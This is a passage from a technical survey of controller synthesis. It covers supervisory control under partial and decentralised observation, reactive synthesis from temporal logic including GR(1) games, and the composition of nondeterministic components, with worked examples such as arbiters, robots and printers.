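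A smaller reference language makes the test weaker and can allow more behaviour. Cai and colleagues recommend using as the reference the behaviour that the best supervisor would allow with full observation, because control prevents everything outside it anyway. Their algorithm computes the largest controllable sublanguage and takes it as the reference. It then computes the largest relatively observable sublanguage of that reference, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The result is controllable and observable, and contains the largest controllable and normal sublanguage. In one of their small examples, the relative-observability step ends with a nonempty language after four rounds, while the largest normal sublanguage is empty.

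*Characterizations and Effective Computation of Supremal Relatively Observable Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) described the largest relatively observable sublanguage as the largest fixed point of an operator on languages, much as Ramadge and Wonham had described K↑. For languages that finite automata describe, applying the operator repeatedly reaches this fixed point in finitely many steps.

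### Tracking the possible states

A supervisor can implement such decisions by keeping a *state estimate*, the set of states the plant might be in given the record so far. The estimate starts with the initial state and every state that permitted hidden events can reach from it. When the supervisor sees an event, it drops the states where that event was impossible, replaces each remaining state with those the event leads to, and again adds every state that permitted hidden events can reach. For the release agent, the estimate is {ready, ready and frozen} at first, {rolling, rolling and frozen} after *start*, and {held, held and frozen} after *staged*. The supervisor then refuses *go live* because it leads from one state in the last set to a forbidden state.

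Checking whether a language is observable takes time polynomial in the number of states, because it only requires comparing histories in pairs. The check runs two copies of the automaton side by side, moving them together on visible events and separately on hidden ones. Each pair of states they reach corresponds to two histories that look alike, and the check searches for a controllable event that is allowed in one state and forbidden in the other. An automaton with n states has at most n² such pairs.

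Constructing the supervisor is harder. Wonham and colleagues cite a 1989 result by John Tsitsiklis that no polynomial-time method can construct one in general, even for a language already known to be observable, unless NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. A plant with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty estimates, which is over a million for 20 states. If the designer already has an observable language, the supervisor can update a single estimate while the plant runs instead of listing them all, and each update takes little computation.

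Cai and colleagues show that the full list has no more estimates than there are states if the projection has the *observer* property. A projection has this property if, whenever the visible record of a run could be extended to that of a completed task, the run itself has a matching continuation. When the property holds, their algorithm for relative observability takes polynomial time. Checking the property also takes polynomial time. If it fails, the designer can restore it by making more events visible, which may mean adding sensors.

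Finding a good observable language is a separate problem from updating an estimate. It is easy to check whether any safe supervisor exists. A supervisor that refuses every controllable event allows the least behaviour possible, so if it is unsafe, every other supervisor is too. It is harder to find a nonblocking supervisor that no other improves on, partly because the estimate depends on the supervisor's own decisions. In the editing example, the initial estimate contains two states if the supervisor permits u and one if it does not. An exact method therefore has to search over combinations of estimates and decisions.

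Cai and colleagues mention earlier procedures that find a maximal solution when the language contains every prefix of its strings, but the resulting supervisor may block if only some strings count as completed tasks. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) uses this kind of state information to synthesise a supervisor that enforces requirements about what an observer can predict. It proves that the supervisor is maximally permissive. The complexity of the synthesis is exponential in the size of the system and in how far ahead the predictions reach. According to the paper, this seems unavoidable because synthesis under partial observation is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

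Hierarchical supervision computes the supervisor on a smaller, high-level model. When some events are hidden, this model can misrepresent what the supervisor will be able to distinguish, because two high-level histories may look alike even though no detailed runs corresponding to them do. *Observation consistency* rules this out by requiring that any two high-level histories that look alike have corresponding detailed runs that also look alike. A modified version, in which the first detailed run can be fixed in advance, ensures that the largest normal sublanguage is the same at both levels.

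Komenda and Masopust (2022), in *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, showed that checking either condition is PSPACE-hard and left open whether an algorithm exists. Miao, Komenda and colleagues (2026), in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, proved that both problems are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve them for every plant. Their proof needs only five events. Algorithms do exist for plants in which every cycle contains a visible event that also appears in the high-level model, and checking these plants is PSPACE-complete. For other plants, designers can use stricter conditions that are easy to check, but these reject some models that would have worked.

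### Several supervisors with different views

Large systems often have several supervisors, each of which sees and controls only some of the events. In the most studied arrangement, the supervisors do not share their observations, and any supervisor that controls an event can block it. *Co-observability* then replaces observability as the required condition. It holds if, whenever the specification forbids a controllable event that the plant could execute, at least one supervisor that controls the event can tell from its own observations that the event must be blocked. Suitable supervisors exist exactly when the language is controllable and co-observable. With a single supervisor, this reduces to the earlier theorem.

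For example, suppose that *go live* is forbidden after an incident or a failed test. One supervisor sees incidents, another sees test results, and both can refuse *go live*. The language is co-observable because one of them always sees the reason for refusing. Suppose instead that *go live* is allowed only if two databases run the same version, and each supervisor sees the upgrade of only one database. If only the first database has been upgraded, the first supervisor cannot rule out that both have been, and the second cannot rule out that neither has. *Go live* is allowed in both of those cases, so neither supervisor can refuse it without also blocking a legitimate release.

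Checking co-observability takes time polynomial in the number of states for a fixed number of supervisors, but it is PSPACE-hard when the number of supervisors is not fixed. *A New Approach for Verification of Delay Coobservability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021), which also allows for delays, gives a bound for n supervisors that includes the number of states raised to the power n + 1. For a thousand states, this factor alone is a billion with two supervisors and 10¹⁸ with five. Co-observability is also not preserved under unions, so in general there is no best set of supervisors. According to Wonham and colleagues, letting the supervisors communicate has made design extremely difficult, because what each should send depends on what the others will decide.

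Another option is to combine the supervisors' decisions using exclusive-or. In the database example, the first supervisor sends 1 if its database has been upgraded, and the second sends 1 if its database has not. A central device then permits *go live* exactly when the two bits differ. This rule solves a problem that is impossible to solve if either supervisor can veto the event.

The extra power makes the general design problem undecidable. Yin (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every finite plant and specification, whether two supervisors that each send one bit can succeed under the exclusive-or rule. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a finite list of replacement rules, each of which may be applied in either direction, can turn one given word into another. Emil Post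 showed in 1947 that this problem is undecidable.

Yin constructs a plant in which each supervisor observes one word and chooses a bit. In some runs both observe the same word and the specification requires equal bits, so they must use the same rule for assigning bits to words. In other runs their words differ by one replacement, and the bits must again be equal. All words that can be turned into one another must therefore receive the same bit. In a final run, the supervisors observe the two given words and must choose different bits. Suitable supervisors exist exactly when neither word can be turned into the other, so an algorithm for designing the supervisors would also solve Post's problem.

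The argument depends on the exclusive-or rule, which can force two bits to be equal without fixing their value. With a veto, refusing *go live* requires only that at least one supervisor refuse it, so the construction fails. This is consistent with the existence of algorithms for co-observability. Yin leaves open which other ways of combining decisions are decidable.

In 2004, Stavros Tripakis had already proved that a related problem, in which each supervisor may send its entire record to the centre, is undecidable. Yin describes the new result as strictly stronger because it allows only one bit and fixes the rule in advance. But neither theorem implies the other, since two supervisors may fail with one bit each and succeed with full records.

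In Yin's proof, each supervisor can also use any function of its record, including functions that need unlimited memory. With a fixed memory limit, an algorithm could in principle try every pair of finite automata within that limit. But a supervisor with five memory states, four visible events and one output bit has about 3 × 10¹⁵ possible transition and output tables, many of them equivalent, and the algorithm would have to search through pairs of them.

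## Synthesis from temporal logic as a game, 1957–2026

Ramadge and Wonham had the designer supply an automaton of the wanted behaviour. Computer scientists studied a related problem in which the designer writes a logical formula instead. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a logical requirement on a circuit's inputs and outputs, and either constructs a circuit that meets it or shows that none exists. The circuit receives inputs forever and must produce each output knowing only the inputs so far. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969, and Rabin solved it another way in 1972. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues recall in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (2016) that these solutions still seemed far from practical use.

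In the early 1980s, researchers extracted programs from proofs that a specification could be satisfied. This works for programs without inputs, but a program with inputs that is extracted this way may be correct for only some of them. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner, along with two other groups, argued that the program must satisfy its specification whatever inputs it receives. They treated the problem as an infinite game between the program and its environment. This approach is called *reactive synthesis*. A specification is *realisable* if the program has a winning strategy.

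Ehlers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coffee machine. After each press of the button, it must grind for two steps and then brew for three steps without grinding. Some runs satisfy this, for example if nobody presses the button. But if the user presses it in steps 1 and 2, the machine must not grind in step 3 because of the first press, and must grind in step 3 because of the second. The controller cannot prevent the second press, so the specification is satisfiable but not realisable. The designer can let the machine start each cup later or add the assumption that nobody presses the button while the machine is running.

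### Linear temporal logic

Pnueli had proposed *linear temporal logic* (LTL) for describing programs in 1977. A run is an infinite sequence of steps, and at each step certain basic statements are true or false. Consider an arbiter, a device that shares one resource between two clients. Let r₁ mean that client 1 is requesting the resource and g₁ that the arbiter is granting it to client 1, with r₂ and g₂ for client 2. Three typical formulas are:

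- G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂), "always": the arbiter never grants both clients the resource in the same step.
- F g₁, "eventually": client 1 gets the resource at least once.
- G (r₁ → F g₁), "response": after every request by client 1, a grant follows in the same step or a later one.

X φ means that φ holds at the next step, and φ U ψ means that ψ eventually holds and φ holds at every step until then.

Many tasks end, and for these Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced a finite-trace version, LTLf, in 2013. It uses the same operators, but G covers only the steps through the last one, and the condition after F must hold by the last step. On an infinite run, GF *idle* means that the system is idle infinitely often, but on a finite run it means that the system is idle at the last step, because "eventually" can only refer to that step once the run reaches it. The formula then serves the same purpose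 as a marker state in supervisory control. Ordinary finite automata can recognise the runs that satisfy an LTLf formula, whereas LTL needs automata whose acceptance depends on which states recur forever.

### Solving the game backwards

In each step of the game, the environment chooses the inputs and then the controller chooses the outputs. A strategy assigns outputs to every possible history, and it wins if every run that follows it satisfies the formula. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2015) describes how the five competing tools solved such games for safety specifications. The competition used 569 benchmark problems.

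The algorithm starts with the unsafe states and repeatedly adds the states from which the environment can force the game into the set S collected so far. These are

UPRE(S) = the states q in which some input exists such that every output leads from q into S.

When no more states can be added, the remaining states form the winning region. This resembles the deletion algorithm for plants, but the controller moves after seeing the input, so a state is lost only if there is an input to which every answer fails. In every safety game, either the controller or the environment has a winning strategy. If the specification is unrealisable, the environment's strategy shows the designer why, as the two button presses do for the coffee machine.

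Suppose first that the arbiter must grant every request in the same step or the next one. The state of the game records which clients have requests left over from the previous step. If both do, the arbiter will miss a deadline, because it can grant only one of them. The algorithm therefore adds this state to the unsafe set and, as the table shows, adds no others.

| Left over | Hardest new requests | Answers that stay in the winning region | Left over next |
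|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | both clients | grant either client | the other client |
| client 1 | client 2 | grant client 1 | client 2 |
| client 2 | client 1 | grant client 2 | client 1 |
| both clients | any | none | – |

The winning region consists of the first three states. It leaves the arbiter some choice, and picking one safe answer for each state and input gives a deterministic strategy. One such strategy grants any leftover request first. If there is none, it grants client 1 when client 1 is requesting, and client 2 when only client 2 is. If both clients request the resource in every step, the grants alternate. If the deadline required every grant in the same step as its request, the specification would be unrealisable, because both clients could request the resource in the first step.

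The original requirement, that every request is eventually granted, has no deadline, so no finite run violates it. Instead, the game's state records which clients are waiting, and the arbiter must make "client 1 is not waiting" and "client 2 is not waiting" each true infinitely often. For each goal, the algorithm starts from the goal states and finds the states from which the controller can force a visit to them in one step, in two steps, and so on. It then discards the goal states from which the controller cannot force another visit, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Here it discards nothing, because in every state a grant to either client ends that client's wait. The extracted strategy serves the two clients in turn and needs one bit of memory to record whose turn it is.

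### Cost and the GR(1) fragment

For an arbitrary LTL formula, one first has to build a deterministic automaton that recognises the satisfying runs, and its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ grows from about four billion at n = 5 to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at n = 6. Pnueli and Rosner's problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case.

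Restricting the formulas makes the problem much easier. The best-known restriction is *generalised reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1), whose formulas have the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF b₁ ∧ … ∧ GF bₙ).

If each assumption aᵢ about the environment is true infinitely often, then each of the controller's goals bⱼ must be true infinitely often. The designer can also add safety requirements for the environment and the controller, which restrict the moves each player may make.

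An arbiter needs such an assumption if only the client holding the resource can release it. A client that never released the resource would leave the other waiting forever, and no arbiter could prevent this. Adding the assumption that the resource is free infinitely often, GF *free*, gives the specification GF *free* → (GF *client 1 not waiting* ∧ GF *client 2 not waiting*), which is realisable.

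GR(1) is tractable because the game can be solved directly on the states that the designer's variables describe, without the doubly exponential automaton. The controller pursues its goals in rotation. A state is winning for the current goal if the controller can continue from that goal to the next one, force the game closer to the goal, or keep the game where some assumption stays false. Computing these states takes three nested fixed-point calculations. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives the time as quadratic in the size of the state space. State explosion remains a problem because the state space grows exponentially with the number of variables.

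### Winning by making the assumption false

A GR(1) formula is an implication, so it is true whenever one of its assumptions is false. A controller can therefore win by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues show this with a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows except in the middle column. The robot must visit the upper-left and lower-right corners infinitely often. The assumption is that the obstacle, which is really another robot, visits the lower-left and upper-right corners infinitely often. The obstacle must therefore keep clearing the middle column, so the robot can wait until it can pass.

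When Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to the synthesis tool slugs, it produced a different strategy. Once the obstacle has moved to the upper row, the robot drives into the lower-left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can then never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the formula is true, even though the robot has stopped doing its job. If the obstacle does not move at the start, the robot parks in the middle column instead. This strategy correctly solves the problem as stated, and Majumdar and colleagues report that tools regularly produce such solutions.

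They propose also requiring the strategy to be *non-conflicting*, meaning that after every finite sequence of moves it allows, the environment can still meet all its assumptions. Parking in the corner violates this condition because the obstacle can then never get there. Their algorithm adds a fourth nested fixed-point calculation, but its worst-case time is still quadratic. In the maze, it produces the strategy of waiting and taking turns. If the environment meets its assumptions whenever it can, the resulting strategy also satisfies the goals.

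The arbiter does not need the extra condition, because no arbiter can stop a client from releasing the resource. The condition matters when the controller and its environment can obstruct each other.

Another repair is *obliging games*, which Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues introduced in 2010. The controller must achieve its own goals even if the environment does not meet its assumptions, and must also leave the environment able to meet them. This makes the games harder to win. *Cooperative synthesis* (Bloem and colleagues, 2015) first looks for a controller that makes both assumptions and goals true, and relaxes this demand step by step if there is none. *Assume-admissible synthesis* supposes that the environment plays sensibly for its own objective, which is stronger than supposing that it meets its assumptions when allowed to. This method requires solving two synthesis problems instead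 of one.

### Comparison with supervisory control

A reactive controller chooses its outputs at every step and can therefore force an action, whereas under a supervisor the plant determines which permitted event comes first. In the two-stage rollout, for example, the supervisor can permit *go live* when a release is ready, but an incident may still happen first.

Ehlers and colleagues translate this race into a turn-based game. From the state "held", the controller moves to a position labelled *go live*, one labelled *abort*, or one that permits neither. From the *go live* position, the environment chooses between the release and an incident. From the position that permits neither, the environment can only choose the incident. A strategy may keep several moves open at once, which corresponds to a supervisor that permits several controllable events. A plant with n states and m controllable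 events becomes a game with n(m + 2) states, so 1,000 states and 10 controllable events give 12,000.

Reactive synthesis usually looks for any one winning strategy, because a most permissive one often does not exist. Suppose an arbiter with finite memory always grants a request within b steps. Another arbiter that sometimes waits b + 1 steps is also correct, but the first does not allow that delay. One can keep adding longer delays, but a controller that allowed every finite delay would also allow a client to wait forever. If the specification sets a deadline, it is a safety property, and a most permissive strategy does exist. For the arbiter with a deadline, that strategy consists of the safe answers in the table above.

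Supervisory control also has a most permissive solution for nonblocking, although no LTL formula can express this requirement. A system satisfies an LTL formula if every run does, so removing runs can never make the formula false. Removing runs can, however, make the system block. Consider a printer that delivers some jobs and jams on others, with delivery as its marker state. It is nonblocking because a delivery is always possible. If a fault then makes every job jam, the printer blocks, but every LTL formula that held still holds because all the remaining runs were possible before. Majumdar and colleagues use the same argument to show that the non-conflicting condition cannot be written into a GR(1) formula.

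To express nonblocking, one needs a logic that describes branching. CTL adds the quantifiers A, "on all continuations", and E, "on some continuation". Nonblocking is then

AG EF *marked*,

that is, a marker state always stays within reach. Ehlers and colleagues proved that this kind of formula has a unique most permissive strategy whenever it has any strategy, and that the strategy needs to know only the current state. They also showed that one can translate the basic supervisory control problem into the problem of finding this strategy in polynomial time.

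For plants that run forever, the translation is harder because the plant can have liveness properties of its own. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, write that John Thistle solved the general problem in 1995, but with an algorithm so intricate that, to their knowledge, nobody had implemented it. Replacing the problem with the formula "if the plant meets its assumptions, the specification holds" would let the supervisor satisfy the formula by preventing the plant from meeting its assumptions, as the robot did. They instead translate the problem into an obliging game, which existing methods can turn into an ordinary game on a larger set of states.

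*On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar, 2019) examines when each field's methods can solve the other's problems. Supervisory control can solve reactive synthesis problems with environment assumptions, and the resulting controller never makes those assumptions impossible to meet. Reactive synthesis solves the supervisory control problem only for certain plants, including those described by a safety property alone and those whose liveness no controller can obstruct. If the plant is described by a safety property and its inputs and outputs alternate, the two fields' algorithms reduce to the same calculation.

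A supervisor can meet its liveness specification without ensuring that the plant keeps returning to its marker states. Jiao, Zhang and Cai (2021), in *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior*, consider a robot that must keep inspecting one zone, avoid a dangerous one, and return to a charging point. They applied Thistle and Wonham's method for infinite behaviour and obtained a supervisor that allows the robot to inspect the zone forever without recharging. To prevent this, they require every infinite run to pass through marker states infinitely often.

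### Larger plants in 2025

Two papers from 2025 present methods meant to avoid solving one game on the whole plant. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel, 2025) starts with a GR(1) specification and a plant made of several automata. Its algorithm combines a few of the automata, keeps only the part of the specification that concerns them, and computes the winning region for this smaller problem. Staying in the winning region is a safety property, so it has a most permissive controller, and the algorithm does not rule out anything that the remaining automata may need.

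Some uncontrollable events in the smaller problem may be impossible in the full plant because another automaton prevents them. The algorithm therefore first treats shared uncontrollable events as controllable. It then adds them back as transitions to a dead end, so later steps must ensure they do not occur. Next it simplifies the controlled part by merging states whose differences no longer matter to the rest of the plant, and repeats the process with more automata. Only the last step constructs a controller for the liveness goals.

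In a small worked example, the full plant of three automata has 22 states, but the algorithm never computes a controller for an automaton with more than 14. In experiments, the method solved problems up to 1,000 times larger than the usual method could solve with the same GR(1) engine. With solvers that represent sets of states symbolically, it improved results only sometimes. Merging states to simplify an automaton can create loops of uncontrollable events that the real plant cannot repeat forever, so the algorithm must record these loops and assume that they end. The current version of the paper includes corrections to the one presented at a conference in 2025.

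*Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) constructs a controller from the formula before a particular plant is given. Each possible output has a *prophecy*, a condition on the plant's future behaviour under which that output is safe. In the paper's example, the controller must match the plant's output in the same step, before it can see that output. The universal controller outputs "true" under the prophecy that the plant will output "true", and "false" under the prophecy that the plant will output "false". An algorithm then checks which prophecies hold for a model of a particular plant and produces an ordinary controller.

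If the plant changes, for example when a robot gets a new map, only this second stage needs to run again. Finkbeiner and colleagues proved that, for safety specifications, the method finds a correct controller whenever one exists for the given plant. They report that their prototype, UNICON, scales better than the standard method on problems with large plants. The first stage must still translate the formula into an automaton, which can take doubly exponential space, so the method is most useful when the plant is large and the formula is short.

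## Building a reliable whole from nondeterministic components, 1990s–2016

Supervisory control describes a plant by its language, the set of event strings it can produce. This is too coarse for a nondeterministic plant, in which the same event can lead from one state to several others. Take a robot arm that must grasp a part and deliver it. After *grasp*, the arm either holds the part, so that *deliver* can complete the task, or jams for good. Its language consists of the empty string, *grasp*, and *grasp deliver*. Each of these is a prefix of the completed task, so the arm is nonblocking under the language-based definition, even though it can jam. An arm that never jams has the same language, so a supervisor computed from the language alone permits *grasp* in both cases.

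Control engineers encountered nondeterministic plants when they approximated continuous systems by finite automata. Yang, Lemmon and Antsaklis (1995), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage in the Discrete-Event Model*, study a controller that switches a physical system among a finite number of settings. The automaton's states are regions of the physical state space, and the controller observes only the system's entry into a new region. Two trajectories that start in the same region under the same setting may enter different regions next, depending on exactly where they started.

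Yang and colleagues therefore count a string as free of deadlock only if the controller can continue from every state in which the string may have ended. By this test, *grasp* is a deadlock for the arm that may jam. They also have to change the definition of controllability, because one setting allows several region changes and the controller cannot forbid them individually. The new definition requires that after every acceptable string, there is a setting whose possible results are all acceptable. A largest controllable language still exists, and they derive a formula for it.

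### Describing more than the language

A *trajectory model* can keep the missing information by recording the events that the plant refused as well as those that occurred. The arm that may jam has a trajectory in which *grasp* occurs and the arm then refuses *deliver*, while the reliable arm has no such trajectory. A specification can rule out such refusals. The model is larger, however, because a plant with n events has up to 2ⁿ possible sets of refused events at each step.

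Trajectories still do not always show when a choice was made. Suppose two parcel sorters each execute *load*, then *move*, then either *north* or *south*. The first fixes the direction during *load*, and the second during *move*. In both, only *move* is possible after *load*, and only one direction is possible after *move*, so they produce the same events and refusals. But a controller that sees the sorter's state after *load* can prepare for the right direction only with the first sorter.

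*Simulation* and *bisimulation* compare systems state by state. A state t simulates a state s if, whenever an event can take s to some s′, the same event can take t to some t′ that simulates s′. Bisimulation requires a single relation between states that is a simulation in both directions. The two arms simulate each other. The arm that may jam can match every move of the reliable one by holding the part, and the reliable arm can match a jammed arm, which makes no further moves. The arms are not bisimilar, because a jammed arm cannot match *deliver*.

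Requiring the closed loop to be bisimilar to the specification exposes dead ends like this one. Branching requirements, such as "a marker state is always reachable", also carry over from the specification to the closed loop, provided that matching states are either both marked or both unmarked. But the designer must then specify when each choice becomes fixed, as well as which strings are acceptable. Bisimilarity also rules out a closed loop that only omits an optional branch of the specification. Requiring only that the specification simulate the closed loop allows such omissions, but dead ends then need a separate check.

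The remaining approach, from Heymann and Lin, translates the nondeterministic plant into a deterministic one with imaginary hidden events. For the robot arm, *grasp* would lead to a new state, followed by the imaginary event *held* or *jammed*. The deletion algorithm from supervisory control removes the jammed state because no path from it leads to completion. It then removes the state after *grasp* because nothing can prevent *jammed*. The supervisor must therefore disable *grasp*, but then the arm cannot complete its task, so no nonblocking supervisor exists.

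This translation makes the existing theory applicable, but synthesis under partial observation takes more computation. If the controller can also observe each action's outcome, the imaginary events become visible and the extra computation is unnecessary. Research on behaviour composition assumes that the controller can observe these outcomes.

### Delegating actions to components

Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sebastian Sardiña posed the behaviour composition problem for nondeterministic components in 2007, building on research into combining web services. *Automatic behavior composition synthesis* (De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardiña, 2013) gives the full theory. The designer starts with a set of existing components, such as devices or programs, each described by a finite automaton that may be nondeterministic. The designer also describes a *target*, a deterministic automaton for a device that does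 not exist but that a user should be able to operate as if it did.

At each step, the user requests an action that the target allows, and the controller delegates it to one of the components. Formally, a controller is a function P, where P(h, a) = k means that after history h it sends action a to component k. The history includes the states that the components have passed through, so the controller observes the outcome of every action. The components can share an environment, such as a water tank, whose state affects which actions are possible.

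The controller *realises* the target if it can serve every sequence of requests that the target allows, whatever the outcomes of earlier actions, and if every component can safely stop whenever the target may stop. Such a controller is called a *composition*. It chooses which component performs each requested action, whereas an automated planner normally chooses the action itself.

In one example, the target alternates between *print* and *tidy*. Component B1 is a printer that can print only when it is ready and tidy only when it is dirty. Printing may leave it ready or dirty, and tidying makes it ready again. Component B2 can always tidy the room but cannot print, and its tidying does not clean B1. B1 starts ready, and both components can stop in any state. The table lists the result of each delegation.

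| Next request | State of B1 | If B1 gets the request | If B2 gets the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| print | ready | B1 becomes ready or dirty | impossible |
| print | dirty | impossible | impossible |
| tidy | ready | impossible | B1 stays ready |
| tidy | dirty | B1 becomes ready | B1 stays dirty |

The right controller sends *print* to B1. It sends *tidy* to B1 if B1 is dirty and to B2 otherwise. A controller that always sent *tidy* to B2 would work until B1 first became dirty, then fail at the next *print*.

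### Simulation against an adversary

Checking whether the components together simulate the target, in the ordinary sense, is not a reliable way to find such controllers automatically. B1 alone simulates this target, because it can match every *print* by becoming dirty and every *tidy* by becoming ready. But the controller cannot make the printer dirty, and if B1 stays ready after a *print*, it cannot serve the *tidy* that follows. Comparing languages is equally misleading, since every string of the target is also a string of B1.

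De Giacomo and colleagues therefore define a stricter relation, *ND-simulation*, where ND stands for nondeterministic. Leaving out the shared environment, it is a set R of pairs (t, s), in which t is a state of the target and s lists the states of all the components. For every pair in R and every action a that the target allows in t, there must be a component k such that

- k can perform a in s, and
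- for every s′ that may result, the pair (t′, s′) is in R, where t′ is the target's next state.

If the target may stop in t, all the components must also be able to stop in s. The controller chooses k before it learns the outcome, so the same k must work for every outcome. The controller can respond to the outcome when it serves the next request.

The union of two ND-simulations is an ND-simulation, so there is a largest one. The algorithm computes it as a greatest fixed point. It starts with all pairs that satisfy the condition on stopping, then repeatedly deletes each pair in which some request has no suitable component, until nothing changes. A composition exists exactly when the pair of initial states remains.

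The example has four pairs, one for each row of the table. The algorithm deletes only the pair in which *print* is next and B1 is dirty, because neither component can print in that state. When *tidy* is next and B1 is dirty, choosing B2 would lead to the deleted pair, so only B1 remains suitable. The initial pair, *print* with B1 ready, remains, so a composition exists.

Without B2, the first round also deletes the pair in which *tidy* is next and B1 is ready. The next round deletes the initial pair, since printing may leave B1 ready. The last pair is then deleted too, because *tidy* would lead from it to the initial pair. No composition exists, because the printer might stay clean after printing.

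The controller needs to see B1's state. If that state were hidden, the controller would have to send the first *tidy* to the same component whether or not B1 was dirty. Sending it to B1 would fail if B1 had stayed ready, and sending it to B2 would leave a dirty B1 unable to print. De Giacomo and colleagues call full observation of the components a crucial assumption.

### All the solutions at once

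The largest ND-simulation also provides the controllers. For each surviving pair and request, a table that De Giacomo and colleagues call the *controller generator* lists every component that satisfies the two conditions above. A controller is a composition exactly when it always picks a component from these lists, so the controller generator plays the same role as the most permissive supervisor. Fixing one choice from each list gives a deterministic controller that depends only on the current states of the target and the components.

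In the printer example, every list has one entry. If a third component, B3, could also tidy at any time, the controller could send *tidy* to either B2 or B3 whenever B1 was ready. It might choose by the number of actions so far, and each set of whole numbers would give a different rule, so there would be uncountably many compositions. The generator would still be a small finite table.

The fixed-point calculation excludes a component that can perform the current request if choosing it could leave a later request impossible to serve. In a larger example by De Giacomo and colleagues, three robot arms process blocks. The target is an arm that prepares a block, may clean it, paints it, disposes of it and refills the tanks of water and paint. At the start, only arm B can prepare a block, and it must also do the painting, because arm C cannot paint until it has refilled the tanks. Once the block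 is prepared, either arm A or arm B can clean it. But cleaning would return arm B to its starting state, in which it cannot paint, leaving no arm able to paint the block. The generator therefore assigns the cleaning to arm A.

The general-purpose verification tool TLV solved this example in 0.11 seconds and produced an automaton with 16 states and 21 transitions. It treated the problem as a safety game, in which the environment chooses the requests and outcomes and the controller chooses the components. De Giacomo and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and one small example is little evidence of how the approach would perform on larger ones.

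The computation takes time polynomial in the number of states of each component, the target and the environment, but exponential in the number of components. The method from 2007, which translated the problem into a logic for reasoning about programs, was exponential in the number of states as well. Exponential growth in the number of components is unavoidable in the worst case, because the problem is EXPTIME-hard even if every component is deterministic and the environment has only one state.

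### When a component fails

Real devices sometimes behave differently from their models, and De Giacomo and colleagues consider five such failures. A component may freeze and later resume in the same state. Its state, or the environment's, may change in a way that the model rules out. A component may also fail permanently, or return after the controller has treated it as permanently lost.

The first three failures require no new computation. If a component freezes, the controller picks another from the list, or waits if there is none. The ND-simulation does not depend on where the system started, so if a state changes unexpectedly, the controller checks whether the new pair belongs to it. For example, if somebody cleans B1 by hand before the *tidy* request, the new pair is still in the relation, and the controller sends *tidy* to B2. If somebody spills toner on B1 before the *print* request,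 the new pair is not in the relation, and no controller can guarantee the target from there.

If a component fails permanently, some pairs in the old relation may have depended on it. But every pair that is still good without the component was also good with it, so the algorithm can drop the failed component's state from each pair and resume the deletions from there. When B2 fails, for example, the algorithm starts with the three surviving pairs rather than all four. When a component returns, the existing pairs remain good, and the algorithm needs to test only the others. Both methods give the same result as starting again, usually with fewer rounds of deletion.

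A system can also keep working after a failure by dividing the work differently. If arm B breaks down just after it has painted a block, arms A and C can take over its work. Arm C refills the tanks and can then prepare and paint the next block, while arm A does the cleaning and disposal. This division of labour would not have worked at the start, because arm C could not have painted the first block.

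These repairs assume that some other mechanism detects the failure and identifies its type. A controller that treats a permanent failure as temporary may wait forever. The TLV program computes only the generator, not the repairs.

### Composition as supervisory control

Supervisory control has no direct counterpart to choosing between components. Treating all the components together as the plant and the target's language as the specification does not work, because the plant would not show that the same action may be predictable in one component and unpredictable in another. Comparing languages would also wrongly accept B1 on its own.

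In *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition*, Felli, Yadav and Sardina (2016) solve this by representing each request as three events. In the printing example, the first is the user's request, *print*, which is uncontrollable. The second is *send to B1* or *send to B2*, and the supervisor can forbid either. The third, also uncontrollable, gives the component's new state, such as *B1 dirty*. Each outcome has its own event, so the plant is deterministic, and the supervisor sees all of these events. If the chosen component cannot perform the action, the plant reaches a dead end. The marker states are those with no request pending.

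The target is part of the plant, where it determines which requests the user can make. The specification is the set of all strings that end in a marker state, so the supervisor only has to ensure that every request can be completed. The deletion algorithm first removes every state from which no marker state can be reached, including the one in which a *print* request is pending and B1 is dirty. It then removes the state just before this request, since the supervisor cannot prevent the user from making the request. Sending *tidy* to B2 while B1 is dirty would lead to this second state, so the supervisor forbids it. The delegations that remain are exactly those in the controller generator.

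Nonblocking normally guarantees only that completion stays possible. Here the guarantee is stronger, because the component's next event after any permitted delegation completes the request. The plant cannot loop while a request is pending. Something must still choose one of the permitted delegations.

Felli and colleagues proved that a nonblocking supervisor exists exactly when a composition exists, and that the most permissive supervisor contains every composition. Their method has the same worst-case complexity as computing the ND-simulation directly. It also lets designers use existing tools for supervisory control, such as TCT, which Felli and colleagues used. They left the question of whether such tools are faster than game solvers or planners to future experiments.

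### The link to planning

Planning with nondeterministic actions can also produce a composition. The planner treats each delegation as an action whose possible results are the component's outcomes and the user's next request. Felli and colleagues describe the goal as maintenance, since the plan must keep serving requests rather than reach a final state. Requests may continue forever, so the plan must contain loops. It therefore resembles a strong cyclic policy, but a composition cannot rely on fairness. It must serve each request as it arrives, so it must work even if B1 becomes dirty every time or never does.

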